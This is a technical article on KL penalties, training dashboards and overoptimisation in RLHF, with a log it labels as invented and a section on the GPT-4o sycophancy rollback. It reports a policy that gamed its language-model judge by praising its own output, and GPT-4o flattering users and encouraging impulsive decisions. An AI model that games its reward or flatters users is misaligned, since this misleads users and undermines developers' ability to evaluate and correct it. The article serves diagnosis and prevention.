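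None of these rules replaces the penalty on divergence from the supervised model, because the sampler receives new weights throughout the run and the limit moves with the policy, as it does in PPO. Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a learned reward model, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the learned reward rose faster and further than with GRPO. That alone could mean better replies or quicker overoptimisation. For the Qwen model they also report a win rate of about 80%, with or without a correction for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark on which a language model compares replies. The win rate is better evidence of quality, but it does not show where quality would peak in a longer run.

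### Recipes that still use learned rewards

Published values of the coefficient β are mostly much larger for training with a learned reward model than in reasoning recipes. The open-instruct library uses a constant 0.05, which is 500 times the value in Ring-Zero. *REBEL* (2024), an older example, used 0.05 with one reward model and 0 with another. The policy was still constrained at 0, because the algorithm also ties each round to the policy from the previous round. The coefficients are hard to compare because reward scales differ. The leading closed labs generally do not publish β for their current models.

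The GLM-5 developers trained their model for conversation and writing in a separate stage, after reasoning and agent training. They combined fixed rules, reward models that output a number, and language models that write an assessment. They describe the numerical reward models as efficient but easier to exploit, and the written assessments as more robust but noisier. They also used replies by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. They do not give a KL coefficient in their account of this stage.

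A final stage repairs some of the damage from the earlier ones. The developers take the final checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers, have the current policy write replies to the prompts those teachers trained on, and reward each token by

log[π_teacher / π].

The average of this quantity over the policy's own text is the negative of the token-by-token reverse KL divergence from the teacher. The GLM-5 recipe thus omits KL from reasoning training and later uses it as the whole objective. The choice of prompts fits the evidence on forgetting, which suggests that limiting divergence protects old skills best when applied to text from the old tasks. But the developers do not compare this stage with a KL penalty applied throughout training.

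Agent training can also use a language model to assign rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training models to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's actions, with another model judging the predictions. The policy learned to raise its score by praising its own output. In response, the developers hid the policy's reasoning from the judge and based part of the reward on a rule-based check that praise could not influence.

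### The curves that belong together

No single curve can show that a run is healthy. A useful dashboard combines the proxy reward, KL from the reference model, entropy, reply length, and quality on held-out prompts, judged by something other than the reward model. For long or asynchronous runs, it also needs to track the gap between the policy and the sampler.

The unpenalised run that Lambert calls healthy comes from the public log of OLMo-2-7B, which was trained with GRPO directly from the pretrained model. The developers recorded the divergence even though it was not part of the objective. However, according to von Csefalvay (2025) in *The post-training instrument cluster*, the TRL library logs KL for GRPO only when β is above zero, so a developer who removes the penalty also loses the measurement unless they compute it separately.

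von Csefalvay offers some warning thresholds from practice:

- PPO clips more than 30% of tokens, or fewer than 1%.
- The average probability ratio between the new policy and the previous one leaves the range from 0.5 to 2.
- The mean reply length differs by more than 30% from the SFT model's.
- More than 20% of replies reach the maximum length.

Von Csefalvay finds that reply length often changes hundreds of steps before a more obvious failure, so it deserves particular attention. A fall in the variance of length can also be a sign that replies are converging on one template, even if the mean stays the same.

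These rules of thumb suit some runs better than others. Tang and colleagues planned for a 30% rise in length, since they raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training. The example code in von Csefalvay's guide also applies the same KL alarm threshold, 0.5, to several logged quantities, including PPO's distance from the previous policy. A KL of 0.5 nats is very small if summed over a whole reply, but very large if averaged per token.

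A small gap between the policy and the sampler does not prove that training is making progress. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) tracks six curves while training an agent to search documents: the sampler gap, the number of turns, reply length, reward, the policy's log-perplexity on the sampled text, and time per step. Two methods ended with almost the same gap, about 0.0033 nats, but one reached a reward of 0.337 and the other no more than 0.30.

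*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines a run as collapsed if the average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps in a row. An explicit definition makes it easier to compare runs fairly, because nobody can decide afterwards which ones collapsed. This one is too slow to use as an alarm, since the developer would have run 200 bad steps before it was triggered.

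### An invented log

The figures below are invented. They describe an RLHF run with a learned reward model, β = 0.02, and the SFT model as the reference. At each checkpoint, people compare 500 of the policy's replies with the SFT model's.

| Step | Proxy reward | KL (nats per reply) | Entropy (nats per token) | Length (tokens) | Human win rate | Sampler gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
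| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 210 | 50% | 0.0004 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.82 | 225 | 58% | 0.0004 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 10 | 0.74 | 250 | 63% | 0.0005 |
| 600 | 1.7 | 18 | 0.66 | 290 | 62% | 0.0005 |
| 800 | 2.0 | 29 | 0.55 | 370 | 55% | 0.0005 |
| 820 | 0.6 | 41 | 0.20 | 900 | 31% | 0.02 |

The run looks healthy up to step 400, with reward, KL and win rate rising together and entropy falling slowly. Between steps 400 and 600 the win rate changes by one point, which is too small to distinguish from noise because each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. But replies are now 38% longer than the SFT model's, which has already triggered a warning under the length rule.

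By step 800 the win rate has dropped another seven points, more than twice the standard error of the difference, while the proxy reward is still rising, which is the pattern of overoptimisation. This can't be detected from the objective, because the reward after the KL penalty also rises, from 1.10 at step 400 to 1.34 at step 600 and 1.42 at step 800. It is also hard to see in the relation between reward and divergence. The reward divided by the square root of KL is 0.41 at step 400, 0.40 at step 600 and 0.37 at step 800, so the straight line that Bai and colleagues observed continues almost unchanged past the peak in quality. Part of the growth in KL comes from longer responses, since total KL nearly triples between steps 400 and 800 but KL per token only about doubles, from 0.040 to 0.078 nats.

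The developer should stop training and return to the step 400 checkpoint. The ratings show no clear difference between steps 400 and 600, but the step 400 policy writes shorter replies and has diverged less from the supervised model. The developer should also confirm its win rate on new prompts, because a high score was part of the reason for choosing it.

If the developer had let the run continue, it would have failed in a different way at step 820, with the proxy reward falling 1.4 points in 20 steps, entropy dropping sharply, and the sampler gap growing fortyfold. Some of the jump in KL may not be real. If the software takes the policy's probabilities from the sampler, a gap of 0.02 nats per token over 900 tokens could account for about 18 of the 41 nats. Raising β would be the wrong response because the likely cause is in the software.

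### Telling a bug from overoptimisation

The proxy reward is usually the first clue to what went wrong. An overoptimised policy earns a high proxy reward, whereas a numerical fault tends to leave the policy unable to do anything. Faults in the reward itself are harder to recognise because the policy succeeds at the wrong task. In Ziegler and colleagues' run with the reversed sign, for example, the measured reward would have looked excellent.

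| | Numerical fault | Faulty reward code | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | crashes | rises | rises |
| Held-out quality | crashes at about the same time | falls early, or never improves | rises, then falls |
| Sampler gap | often grows before the crash | normal | normal |
| Useful test | score the same text with both programs | score replies known to be good or bad | collect new human comparisons on current replies |

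Timing is a less reliable clue. The GLM-5 developers traced one failure to an operation that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. The fast version sometimes selected different tokens for the same input, and performance fell drastically within a few steps, along with entropy. A slower version with repeatable results solved the problem. But the mismatch in Ring-Zero took 800 steps to cause a collapse in one set-up and 2,700 in another, so a run that has been stable for a long time can still contain a bug.

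Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the failure gives stronger evidence of its cause. If the developer changes only the suspected software and the failure disappears in several restarts, a bug probably caused it. If quality declines again at about the same divergence while the reward keeps rising, the reward model is the more likely cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some changes in behaviour pass every check a developer has set up. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

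The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the case resembles the test in which a chat service gave more weight to predicted "Love" reactions, though OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

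Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the other results were good. The user test could not have settled whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured approval, which the new reward encouraged.

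OpenAI published no KL divergence, penalty coefficient or training curves for the update. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model had moved unusually far from its starting point, and the case is not evidence that excessive divergence caused the sycophancy. A KL alarm might well not have gone off, since a model that already flatters the user in one reply in ten can start doing so every time with a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats. OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and treat such behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numerical results look good.
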